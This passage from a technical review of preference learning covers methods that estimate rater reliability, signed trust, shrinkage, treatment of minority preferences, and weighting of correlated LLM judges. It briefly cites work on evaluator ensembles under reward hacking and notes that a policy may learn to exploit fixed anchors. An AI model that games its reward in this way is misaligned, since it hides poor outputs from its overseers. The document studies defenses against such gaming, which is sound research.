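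RE-PO, FA-DPO and RW-DPO thus share one likelihood, but the flip rate can depend on the rater in RE-PO, the features of the pair in FA-DPO, and the individual label in RW-DPO. FA-DPO's seven coefficients are far easier to estimate than a separate weight for each of tens of thousands of comparisons, but they can capture only errors that depend on the chosen features.

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO with label flips that depended on the features of each pair. A randomly initialised logistic model computed a flip probability from those features, and they flipped the label whenever the probability exceeded 0.8. With 40% of labels flipped on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B trained with FA-DPO ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 66.6% for ROPO, the next best method, and 65.0% for DPO. Its win rate over the starting model was 68.5%, compared with 56.1% for DPO.

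These flips suit the method well. Xu and colleagues gave FA-DPO only the length features to make the test harder, but a rule that flips every pair above a threshold is still much easier to learn than human error. With no added flips, a small Pythia model ranked 73.1% of test pairs correctly with FA-DPO and 68.2% with DPO, but FA-DPO did not raise its win rate.

FA-DPO also cannot represent a rater's bias toward long answers. Such a rater would be wrong mostly when voting for the longer answer. But FA-DPO's features are the same whichever response won, so even when two answers differ greatly in length, it assigns the same flip probability to a vote for the longer one as to a vote for the shorter one.

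Its theory relies on the same assumption about the model as RE-PO's. The flip model converges to the right coefficients if the policy already predicts clean preferences correctly, and the policy learns clean preferences if the flip probabilities are correct. Each therefore depends on the other, so the starting point of training matters. On HH-RLHF data with 20% flips, training the flip model first raised test accuracy from 85.0% to 98.6%.

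A model can also estimate a label's reliability from both the rater and the item. In a 2009 model by Whitehill and colleagues, the log-odds that a label is correct equal the rater's skill multiplied by the item's easiness. A rater with a skill of 2 is 88% accurate on an item with an easiness of 1 and 62% accurate on one with an easiness of 0.25. REALM, by Ghiasvand and colleagues, has a version that gives each rater a separate expertise value for each task. In a test with three simulated raters and three question sets, where one rater was reliable on each set, the largest Flan-T5 model scored 61.4%, compared with 54.9% without expertise weights and 64.8% with clean labels. Ghiasvand and colleagues did not report how the model would have scored with a single expertise value per rater.

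### Raters with few labels

All of these estimates are poor for raters who have given few labels. Huang and colleagues found a long tail of MultiPref raters with scores below 0.4, and traced it mainly to people who had labelled very little. Overestimates can be worse. If a new rater gives three labels and all three match the inferred truth, the estimated accuracy is 100% and the log-odds weight is infinite, so that rater overrules everyone else.

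The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards a common value, and pulls harder when there is less evidence. Suppose accuracies across raters have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A beta distribution with that mean and spread is worth 15 labels, because

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.1^2} - 1 = 15$$

In practice this means adding 12 correct and 3 incorrect imaginary labels to every rater's record:

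| Rater's record | Raw accuracy | Raw vote weight | Shrunken accuracy | Shrunken vote weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 correct | 1.00 | Infinite | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 0 of 3 correct | 0 | Minus infinity | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 285 of 300 correct | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.94 | 2.80 |

An average rater, with an accuracy of 0.8, has a vote weight of 1.39. The newcomer with three correct labels now counts for slightly more than an average rater, and the newcomer with none correct counts for about half as much as an average rater. The experienced rater's weight hardly changes. Shrinkage should be stronger when raters differ less. If their accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.05, the common value counts as much as 63 labels. If some raters are experts, as in MultiPref, it makes more sense to shrink each group towards its own average than to shrink all raters towards a single value.

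RE-PO's running average has a similar effect for new raters. After each batch, the new reliability is 90% of the old value plus 10% of the average posterior for the rater's labels in that batch. A rater who has appeared in three batches still gets 73% of their estimate from the starting value. But older labels also lose weight with each update, so for someone with one label per batch, the estimate is never more precise than a plain average of 19 labels, even if they have given thousands. Keeping running totals of the posteriors and the label counts would avoid this, though it would also keep the early posteriors, from when the model had barely started to learn.

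Estimating more numbers per rater than the data can support measurably reduces the trained model's accuracy. On GoEmotions, which has seven categories and raters of similar quality, Dawid-Skene has to estimate 42 free numbers for each rater's confusion matrix. Models trained on its labels were 1.0 to 1.4 points less accurate than models trained on majority votes. REALM, which estimates one number per rater, stayed within 0.2 points of the best alternative when it used all the labels.

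Shrinkage can also make it practical to give a rater a separate weight for each kind of item, by pulling their accuracy on each kind towards their overall accuracy. GPT-4 agreed with human labellers on 85% of general comparisons but graded only 6 of 20 maths cases correctly. If the overall figure counts as 15 labels, the estimate for maths is $(12.75 + 6)/35 = 0.54$, which gives its maths grades a vote weight of 0.14. If it had graded only four maths cases and got one right, the estimate would have been 0.72 and the weight 0.96.

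## What agreement between raters cannot settle

The methods in the previous section judge raters against the other raters' votes or the model in training, and both depend on which raters already have the most weight. A rater who agrees with the current fit gains weight, which moves the fit closer to that rater's views. This process usually converges, but the answer it reaches can be wrong. In the earlier example of three raters, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% fitted the votes just as well as the true accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%.

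### Two opposite solutions with the same fit

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, study this problem in robot control. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns from raters who compare two recorded stretches of a robot's behaviour, called trajectories. It fits one reward function $R$ for everyone and a signed trust $\alpha_k$ for each rater $k$:

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R(A) - R(B))\big)$$

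If A is better by 2 points, a rater picks it 88% of the time with a trust of 1, 50% with a trust of 0, and 12% with a trust of −1. If a rater's trust is negative, training treats their labels as reversed.

If we reverse the sign of the reward and of every trust, A becomes worse by 2 points and the three trusts become −1, 0 and 1. The product inside the formula stays the same, so the three raters still pick A 88%, 50% and 12% of the time. Every possible label has the same probability under both solutions, so collecting more labels cannot show which one is right. A robot trained on the wrong one would learn to do the opposite of what people want.

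RE-PO's flip-rate formula has the same symmetry. If the model's probability $p$ becomes $1-p$ and each rater's reliability $\eta$ becomes $1-\eta$, the probability of every label stays the same.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that this reversal is the only ambiguity that matters, under two conditions. A chain of comparisons must link all the trajectories, and a chain of shared comparisons must link all the raters whose trust isn't zero. (A shared comparison only counts if its two trajectories have different rewards.) Any two solutions that fit equally well are then related by

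$$R' = aR + b, \qquad \alpha'_k = \alpha_k / a$$

for some constants $a \neq 0$ and $b$. The shared comparisons are needed because one rater's labels determine only the product of trust and reward gap. When two raters label the same pair, any change to the gap must rescale both of their trusts by the same factor. TriTrust-PBRL also divides all trusts by the largest one, ignoring signs, which leaves only $a = 1$ and $a = -1$. The constant $b$ is harmless because comparisons depend only on differences.

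In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) had already shown more generally that behaviour alone cannot separate what an agent wants from how rationally it pursues it, even if we favour simple explanations. They conclude that we also need assumptions about what the agent values, which observation alone cannot supply. With raters, the usual assumption is that most are trying to pick the better response.

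### How the starting point selects a solution

TriTrust-PBRL builds this assumption into its initialization. The last layer of the reward model starts at zero, so all trajectories have a reward of zero, and every rater starts with the same small positive trust. The first training step therefore weights all raters equally, as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. If three raters are reliable and one reverses every choice, the reversed labels cancel a third of the reliable raters' contribution to the gradient, and the reward still moves in the right direction. It moves in the wrong direction if three of the four raters reverse their choices.

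The trusts then follow the reward. The derivative of the loss with respect to a rater's trust is

$$\sum \big[\sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta R) - y\big]\,\Delta R$$

where $\Delta R$ is the reward of the first trajectory minus that of the second, and $y$ is 1 if the rater preferred the first and 0 otherwise. At a gap of 2 and a trust of zero, a label that agrees with the reward contributes −1 to this sum, and gradient descent raises the trust. A label that disagrees contributes +1 and lowers it. Random labels cancel out on average. Nothing in this update checks whether the reward itself points the right way.

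The reward and the trusts are trained with separate losses. The reward's loss treats the trusts as constants and weights each rater's labels in proportion to the absolute value of that rater's trust, with the weights averaging 1. For three raters with trusts of 1, −1 and 0.1, the weights are 1.43, 1.43 and 0.14, so a consistently reversed rater keeps as much influence as a reliable one. The trusts' loss treats the reward as constant and leaves out these weights. Without this separation, training could lower the loss by shifting weight to whichever raters are easiest to fit.

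Hosseini and colleagues tested the method with four simulated raters, each labelling 256 pairs that nobody else saw. They ran each mixture of raters 200 times and counted a run as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one:

| Raters | Correct, zero start | Correct, large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
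| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With three reliable raters and one reversed, the average learned trust was 0.84 for the reliable raters and −0.84 for the reversed one. With three reversed raters, the method was just as consistent but always chose the wrong solution.

The researchers attribute the failures in the right-hand column to the trusts following the arbitrary direction of a random reward. That would explain a success rate of about 50%, but not 18% or 36%. The update rule suggests another cause. A large random reward makes confident predictions that match no rater's labels well, so the first update lowers everyone's trust. The trusts start at only 0.01, and dividing by the largest one makes the first step about 100 times as big, which can push all of them below zero. The reward would then learn the opposite of what most raters said. This would also explain why the random start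 did better when most raters were reversed.

A small random start is much safer. When the typical starting gap between two trajectories was at most 0.5, roughly the gap in an ordinary network, at least 92% of runs were correct in every mixture where reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones.

### What counts as a reliable majority

A larger test covered all 66 ways to divide ten raters into reliable, random and reversed, with 100 runs of each. Where reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, the method found the right direction in about 99% of runs with the zero start, compared with 57% with the large random start. When the two groups were equal, the result was close to chance, and when reversed raters outnumbered reliable ones, the method learned the reversed reward. Random raters had little effect except near a tie. "Reliable majority" therefore means more reliable raters than reversed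 ones, even if most raters are random.

Headcount is only a rough guide to the reward's initial direction, though, because the first step adds up the raters' pushes, which depend on how many labels each rater gives and how far their accuracy is from 50%. Suppose eight raters give equal numbers of labels, and six are right 60% of the time while two are right 10% of the time. The six contribute 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 in the right direction and the two contribute 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 in the wrong one, so the reward starts off in the wrong direction even though reliable raters outnumber reversed ones three to one. The ten-rater test could not reveal this because its reversed raters were exactly as consistent as its reliable ones.

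With three reliable raters, the zero start was correct in every run where unreliable raters reversed only part of their labels. A rater who reversed half of their labels at random ended with trust near zero, and one who reversed a quarter ended with slightly positive trust.

### Results in robot control

For the control experiments, Hosseini and colleagues added signed trust to PEBBLE, a method that alternates between improving a reward model and training a policy on it. PEBBLE normally treats all raters alike. Three of the four simulated raters were reliable and one was reversed. No two raters labelled the same pair, so the theorem doesn't apply, and only the shared reward model connects their labels.

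On Sweep-Into, a manipulation task, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. Plain PEBBLE stayed near zero, and so did MCP, which blends preference pairs to dilute wrong labels. RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate. On Cheetah-Run, a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, and the best of the other three methods scored 570. Its advantage was smaller on both tasks when the fourth rater gave random labels instead of reversed ones, which is to be expected because RIME and MCP were not designed for raters who reverse every label.

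A reversed rater can even be more useful than a random one. On Walker-Walk, a walking task, two reliable raters and three random ones led to a score of 263 after 500 comparisons. Replacing one random rater with a reversed one raised the score to 533. Each mixture was run only five times, and the difference had mostly disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

On the same task, the researchers also tried a Dawid-Skene model in place of signed trust. It learned more slowly and levelled off at about 850, compared with 950 for TriTrust-PBRL.

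### The same dependence in RW-DPO and RE-PO

Luo and colleagues point out that RW-DPO has the same symmetry. A policy that ranks every pair the opposite way fits equally well if each weight $w$ becomes $1-w$. The penalty breaks this tie because it adds to the loss for reversing a label but not for trusting it. At a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, each full reversal adds 1.03. If 20 of 100 labels are flips, the total penalty is about 21 for the right solution and about 83 for its opposite. Starting from a plain DPO fit also means that training begins closer to the solution that trusts the labels.

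However, even a large majority of correct labels may not be enough. Luo and colleagues warn that when flips depend on the features of the responses, even a minority of flipped labels can mislead the first fit, and RW-DPO then stays close to that fit. Suppose the more accurate answer is always the better one, but raters always choose the more fluent one. If the more fluent answer is also more accurate in 75% of pairs, 75% of the labels are correct. But a model that always ranks the more fluent answer higher matches every label, so RW-DPO leaves every weight at 1, and TriTrust-PBRL would give every rater full trust.

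In RE-PO, a policy that favors worse responses can lower a good rater's estimated reliability. Suppose the policy gives the worse response a 90% chance of being preferred, and a rater has an estimated reliability of 0.9. If the rater picks the better response, RE-PO gives the label a 50% probability of being correct. If the rater picks the worse response, that probability is 99%. Each correct label of this kind therefore lowers the rater's reliability estimate.

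Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO might fail if the starting model is badly misaligned. They saw no such failure in their experiments, but they always started from models already trained to follow instructions. That earlier training serves as outside evidence about which responses are better, and RE-PO inherits any errors in it.

### Consistent raters with different preferences

All of these methods assume that each comparison has one right answer. RE-PO explicitly assumes that behind every label is a single preference, which one would observe if there were no annotation errors. When raters want different things, the methods can wrongly treat a minority's preferences as errors.

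Suppose ten raters each compare the same 100 pairs of answers. In 50 pairs, one answer is plainly wrong, and all ten raters choose the other. In the remaining 50, both answers are correct, but one is short and one is detailed. Six raters always choose the short answer, and four always choose the detailed one. No one makes a mistake, and all ten would make the same choices again.

Dawid and Skene's procedure starts from the majority vote, which favours the short answer in every contested comparison. The six raters match the inferred truth every time, while the four match it only on the 50 plain comparisons. The four therefore have an estimated accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin toss, so their votes get zero weight, and further rounds do not change this.

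The result depends on how many comparisons are contested:

| Contested share of comparisons | Estimated accuracy of the four | Their vote weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 30% | −0.85 |

In the last row, the method counts the four raters' votes backwards everywhere, including on the plain comparisons, where they are always right.

Weighting also hides the disagreement. A Bradley-Terry fit to the unweighted votes scores the short answer $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ points higher, so the reward model predicts that 40% of people will disagree. Once the four raters who disagreed have a weight of zero, all the remaining votes favour the short answer, and the fit treats a 60–40 split as unanimous.

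Dataset builders sometimes remove raters with low scores altogether. *MACE*, a widely used model of crowd labels, treats each label as either the true answer or spam and gives each rater a competence score. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), which studies how filtering out spammers distorts the remaining labels, notes that earlier projects excluded raters whose competence fell below a chosen threshold. In the example above, such a threshold could remove everyone who prefers detailed answers.

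Something similar may affect RE-PO's reliability estimates for MultiPref, where most disagreements were not errors. The raters with low estimates could include careful people with unusual tastes as well as careless ones.

The labels do contain some evidence that separates careless raters from those who really disagree. A careless rater's errors fall on all kinds of comparison, but the four raters in the example differ from the others only on the contested ones, always together and in the same direction. A model with one accuracy per rater does not use this pattern. *NUTMEG* (2025) does, by estimating a true label for each subpopulation of raters as well as each person's competence. In simulations, its competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values and were about as good for minority raters as for majority ones. The inferred labels were less accurate for the minority, which had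 only a quarter as much data. The accuracy of the minority labels fell by a further 4 points on average as the share of spam rose from 0 to 25%, because some items had too few minority raters to tell real disagreement from spam.

### The weights hidden in ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias show in *The Sign Estimator* (2025) that an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit already contains a hidden weighting, so leaving out reliability weights does not make everyone's preferences count in proportion to their strength.

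They suppose that each person has a vector $\beta$, which gives the value they place on each feature of a response, and that the aim is to find the population's average $\beta$. If the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution, the fit instead points in the direction of a weighted average. Each person's weight is the average of

$$\sigma'(d) = P(1-P)$$

over the comparisons, where $d$ is how much the person prefers one response to the other and $P = \sigma(d)$ is the chance that they choose it. This is the variance of their choice. It is 0.25 for someone with no preference, 0.20 at a preference of 1 point and 0.05 at 3 points. The fit therefore gives more weight to people whose choices are uncertain.

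For example, suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B by 1 point and the other 30% prefer B by 5 points. The average preference for A is $0.7 - 1.5 = -0.8$, so people are worse off with A on average. But the first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins 51% of comparisons and gets a positive score. The result would hardly change if the second group preferred B by 50 points, because a comparison records which response someone chose but not how strongly they preferred it.

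A person's influence on the fit is their weight times the strength of their preferences. As preferences get stronger, this product levels off instead of falling to zero. Someone whose preferences typically run to 10 points has about 1.9 times the influence of someone whose preferences run to 1 point. Ordinary fitting thus caps the influence of strong preferences, much as the Huber loss caps the influence of large residuals. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the fit ignores the people with the strongest preferences in the limit.

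A signed trust partly offsets this cap, because it is larger for people whose choices are more predictable. But predictable choices can come from careful judgement or from strong feelings, and the product $\alpha_k\,\Delta R$ does not show which, so a rater who cares little about the difference between two answers looks the same as one who answers carelessly.

The Sign Estimator replaces the usual log loss with a count of the recorded choices that the reward model orders wrongly, regardless of margin. This recovers the average person's ranking if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, because the more popular response in each pair then also has the higher average value. Preferences in the 70–30 example are not symmetric. The response wins 51% of comparisons, so the Sign Estimator would also rank it too high.

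The researchers tested the Sign Estimator on 200 AI-simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The simulated preferences were not symmetric. Compared with ordinary fitting, the Sign Estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preference from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs that the estimate ordered differently from the true average from 12% to 8%. However, its guaranteed error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a standard estimator.

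### Choosing what to estimate

Liu and colleagues describe the choice of target as the central statistical challenge when raters differ. One could estimate an average preference, a separate preference for each group or person, or some robust combination. These targets differ in what they require besides the labels, and in what they recommend for the contested comparisons in the ten-rater example:

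| Aim | Needed besides the labels | Answer in the contested comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Recover one truth | Grounds to believe that a right answer exists and that the labels mostly point to it | Short |
| Follow the average preference | How strongly people feel, or grounds to assume symmetry | Depends on how strongly each side feels |
| Model groups separately | Who gave each label, how many groups there are and which one a user belongs to | Short for some users, detailed for others |
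| Protect the worst-off group | Who gave each label, how many groups there are and a common scale for their rewards | Perhaps one of medium length |

Inferring a single true answer from raters' judgments makes sense when they are checking a calculation or a date, but on matters of taste it treats the majority's preference as fact.

Modelling groups separately avoids this but needs more data about people. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicts how individual raters would judge the offensiveness of a text, using their survey answers and demographics instead of an ID number. It can then flag texts where the targeted group would probably disagree with the majority. Raters' race, views on toxic content and social media use worked about as well as full demographic details.

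*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) groups raters by their choices, then trains one policy to maximise the lowest average reward across the groups, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. To find the groups, it starts with one reward model per group, assigns each rater to the model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices taken together, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats. A few choices can be enough to place a rater when tastes are distinct. If each model gives its own group's choices a probability of 70% and the other group's choices 30%, ten choices on which the groups differ favour the right group by $(0.7/0.3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1.

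They also prove that a policy trained on a single reward must fall short of what is best for a group, by an amount that grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive. In their experiments, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different tastes. The researchers varied the size of the groups, trained a single reward model on everyone's choices, and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. The win rates are against that model before this training:

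| Training data | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

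At a 10:1 ratio, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than chance. MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate without lowering the majority's. However, its reward models seem to come from equal groups, so the first row is the fairest comparison. The test also used only 50 prompts.

Grouping is harder when each person gives few labels. Aouad and colleagues ran the same grouping algorithm on their simulated people, with five comparisons each. Two groups did better than a single Bradley-Terry fit, but three or five groups did worse than two. The Sign Estimator did better than all of them without data on who gave each label.

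Protecting the worst-off group also requires comparing rewards between groups, which raters' preference choices alone do not allow. Adding 3 points to every score in one group's reward model leaves all of its predicted choices unchanged but can change which group appears worst off. A further rule has to set a common zero, for example by measuring each group's gain over the starting model. A similar rule has to set a common scale, because a group whose members choose more consistently will have larger reward gaps.

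A max-min objective also protects groups that may not deserve it. If one group consists of raters who reverse every label, its reward function is the negative of everyone else's. Any gain for one group is then an equal loss for the other, so the highest possible minimum is zero, which means producing responses that neither group prefers to an average one. TriTrust-PBRL would invert the reversed labels and learn from them. Choosing between the two methods therefore means deciding whether the dissenting raters are wrong or want something else, and their labels alone may not show which.

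### Facts, values and outside evidence

A few anchors, such as answers that someone has verified, can resolve the sign ambiguity. Suppose the right solution orders 80% of verified pairs correctly and its opposite orders 20% correctly. If we choose the solution that orders more of ten verified pairs correctly, and toss a coin if they tie, we choose the right one 98% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using outside anchors in future work but do not test them.

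Errors that affect only some comparisons are harder to find. In the fluency example, the wrong model orders 75% of randomly chosen verified pairs correctly, a score that a good model could also get if the labels were noisy. Its accuracy drops to zero on pairs where the more fluent answer is the less accurate one. To find the error, someone has to suspect fluency and collect verified pairs of that kind. Even then, anchors that work on a fixed dataset may become less useful once a policy searches for responses that exploit them.

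Anchors can also show whether dissenting raters are careful. In the ten-rater example, anyone can check the answers to the 50 plain comparisons. Estimating reliability from those alone gives all ten raters an accuracy of 100%, so the four who prefer detailed answers keep their full weight, and the weighted data still show the 60–40 split in the contested comparisons. This requires separating the checkable comparisons from the contested ones, which is hard when a response mixes facts with matters of taste.

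No anchor of this kind exists for the contested comparisons, because both answers are correct. A developer could instead supply a rule, such as keeping answers short unless the user asks for detail. A low weight for raters who choose the detailed answer would then measure how well they follow the rule, not how well they judge quality.

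## Combining the scores of several reward models or judges

Human raters usually see only part of the data, but reward models and AI judges can score every response. This makes it easier to estimate how large each source's errors are and how often two sources err together. Inverse-variance weighting accounts for the size of the errors but assumes that they are independent, which is far from true for AI judges.

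### Putting scores on a common scale

Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 4 across responses, and a judge's scores out of 5 have a standard deviation of 0.5. An unweighted average gives the reward model eight times the judge's influence, regardless of which is more reliable.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, therefore subtract one constant from each source's scores and divide by another:

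$$r_j = \frac{s_j - \mu_j}{\tau_j}$$

They estimate both constants on responses set aside for this. They aim for a response that is one point better to score one point higher on average, whichever source scores it. Checking this requires a common target, such as human ratings. Dividing by the standard deviation would instead give every source the same spread, so the scores of a judge that scores at random would vary as much as those of a good one.

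A calibrated score is then $r_j = q + b_j + e_j$, where $q$ is the response's quality, $b_j$ is source $j$'s general leniency on this prompt, and $e_j$ is its error on this response. Leniency doesn't affect the choice between responses to the same prompt, so the weights only need to account for $e_j$.

### Minimum-variance weights

Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the errors, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The weights $w$ must sum to 1 to keep the combined score on the common scale, and its error then has variance $w^\top \Sigma w$. Minimising this with a Lagrange multiplier gives the condition that every entry of $\Sigma w$ is the same, so

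$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. With uncorrelated errors, this is inverse-variance weighting.

For a careful judge with a standard error of 1 and a rough judge with a standard error of 2, the weights are proportional to $4-2\rho$ and $1-2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors:

| Error correlation | Careful judge's weight | Rough judge's weight | Variance |
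|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the rough judge makes the same errors as the careful judge, but larger. When the careful judge is 1 point too high, the rough judge is 1.6 points too high on average. If the careful judge gives a 6 and the rough judge gives a 9, the gap suggests that both scores are too high, and the best estimate is 1.33 × 6 − 0.33 × 9 = 5. Unlike a negative trust in TriTrust-PBRL, a negative weight here does not mean that the judge is usually wrong.

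There are two good reasons to rule out negative weights. First, they depend heavily on the estimated correlation. If the true correlation is 0.2, the weights in the last row give a variance of 1.87, compared with 1.45 for a plain average. Second, once the combined score becomes a training reward, a negative weight rewards the policy for responses that the rough judge scores low, even when they deserve low scores. There is no simple formula for the best weights when none can be negative, but standard quadratic programming finds them. For the last row, they are 1 and 0.

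Correlations between judges' errors affect the best weights even when the judges are equally accurate. Suppose three judges each have an error variance of 1. Two are near-duplicates whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent. The best weights are 0.26 for each near-duplicate and 0.47 for the third judge, but they reduce the error variance of the combined score by only 7%, from 0.51 with a plain average to 0.47.

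### The effective number of judges

Suppose $J$ judges have the same error variance $\sigma^2$, and their errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their mean adds up $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances:

$$\frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

$J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise. Four judges with an error correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ count as $4/2.5 = 1.6$. Ten would count as 1.8, and adding more could never raise the count above $1/\rho = 2$. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would make the original four count as 2.5. If every pair has the same correlation, the minimum-variance weights are all equal, so reweighting cannot help.

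When the weights sum to 1, any error that all the judges share equally also carries over in full to the combined score. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal such an error. If four judges all overrate a long answer by 1 point, their scores are the same as if the answer were 1 point better. A penalty for disagreement between judges doesn't catch the error either, because raising every score by the same amount leaves the disagreement unchanged.

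An outside measure of quality can reveal errors that judges share, but noise in that measure also looks like shared error. Suppose four judges have independent errors with a variance of 1, and these are measured against human ratings whose errors also have a variance of 1. The measured errors then have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 between any two judges, so the four judges seem equivalent to only 1.6 independent judges. Afrin and Shihab remove this effect by using two quality measures with independent errors. The minimum-variance weights do not need this correction, because the noise adds the same amount to the variance whatever the weights are.

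### How similar the errors of language models are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured error correlations among nine models acting as judges. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took four tests of 1,000 items each. Three tests used language-inference datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item, and the majority label counted as the truth. In two of these, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judge chooses the better of two responses, as in preference training.

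| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights from the inverse correlation matrix | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
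| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The prediction in the last row comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own error pattern on easy, medium and hard items but voted independently of the others. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if the judges had voted independently.

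Choosing judges from different developers only slightly reduced the correlation between them. On MNLI, pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Contested items can exaggerate these figures, because judges who side with a large minority of people are all marked wrong together. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. By the same measure, ten human labels counted as 4.0 to 5.8 across the three language-inference datasets.

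Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote is too strong, because the effective number describes an average with equal weights. On SNLI, giving all the weight to Claude Sonnet 4.5 closes almost half of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges. But finding out which judge to favour took labelled data here.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied many more models using multiple-choice questions, and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 60% for 71 models on one leaderboard, where random errors would give 33%, and 42% for 349 models on another, where random errors would give 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.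 Goel and colleagues (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that also includes the probabilities models give to each answer.

Part of this pattern could come from mistakes in the answer keys, since good models would agree on an answer wrongly marked as incorrect. But models also make similar errors on specialised tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

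### Learning reliability without labels

Weak supervision methods combine many imperfect automatic labels into better ones with little or no labelled data. Their label models, such as the early Dawid-Skene model, estimate each source's accuracy from how often the sources agree.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the calculation can be very short. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, each judge is equally accurate on both, and the judges err independently. Write $a_j = 2\eta_j - 1$, where $\eta_j$ is judge $j$'s accuracy, so that $a_j$ is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Let $m_{jk}$ be the rate at which judges $j$ and $k$ agree minus the rate at which they disagree. Then $m_{jk} = a_j a_k$, and with three judges,

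$$a_1^2 = \frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}$$

The three pairs of raters in the earlier EM example agreed on 74, 58 and 56 of their 100 comparisons, so the values of $m$ are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. This gives $a_1^2 = 0.64$ and an accuracy of 90% for rater 1. EM took dozens of rounds to find the same value. $a_1$ could also be −0.8, and EM has the same ambiguity.

This calculation gives wrong estimates when judges share errors. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time, but the first two share errors and agree on 80% of items, while the third is independent and agrees with each of them on 58%. The formula estimates the accuracy of the first two at 89% and the third at 60%. The log-odds rule then gives the first two a combined weight about ten times the third's, although all three are equally accurate.

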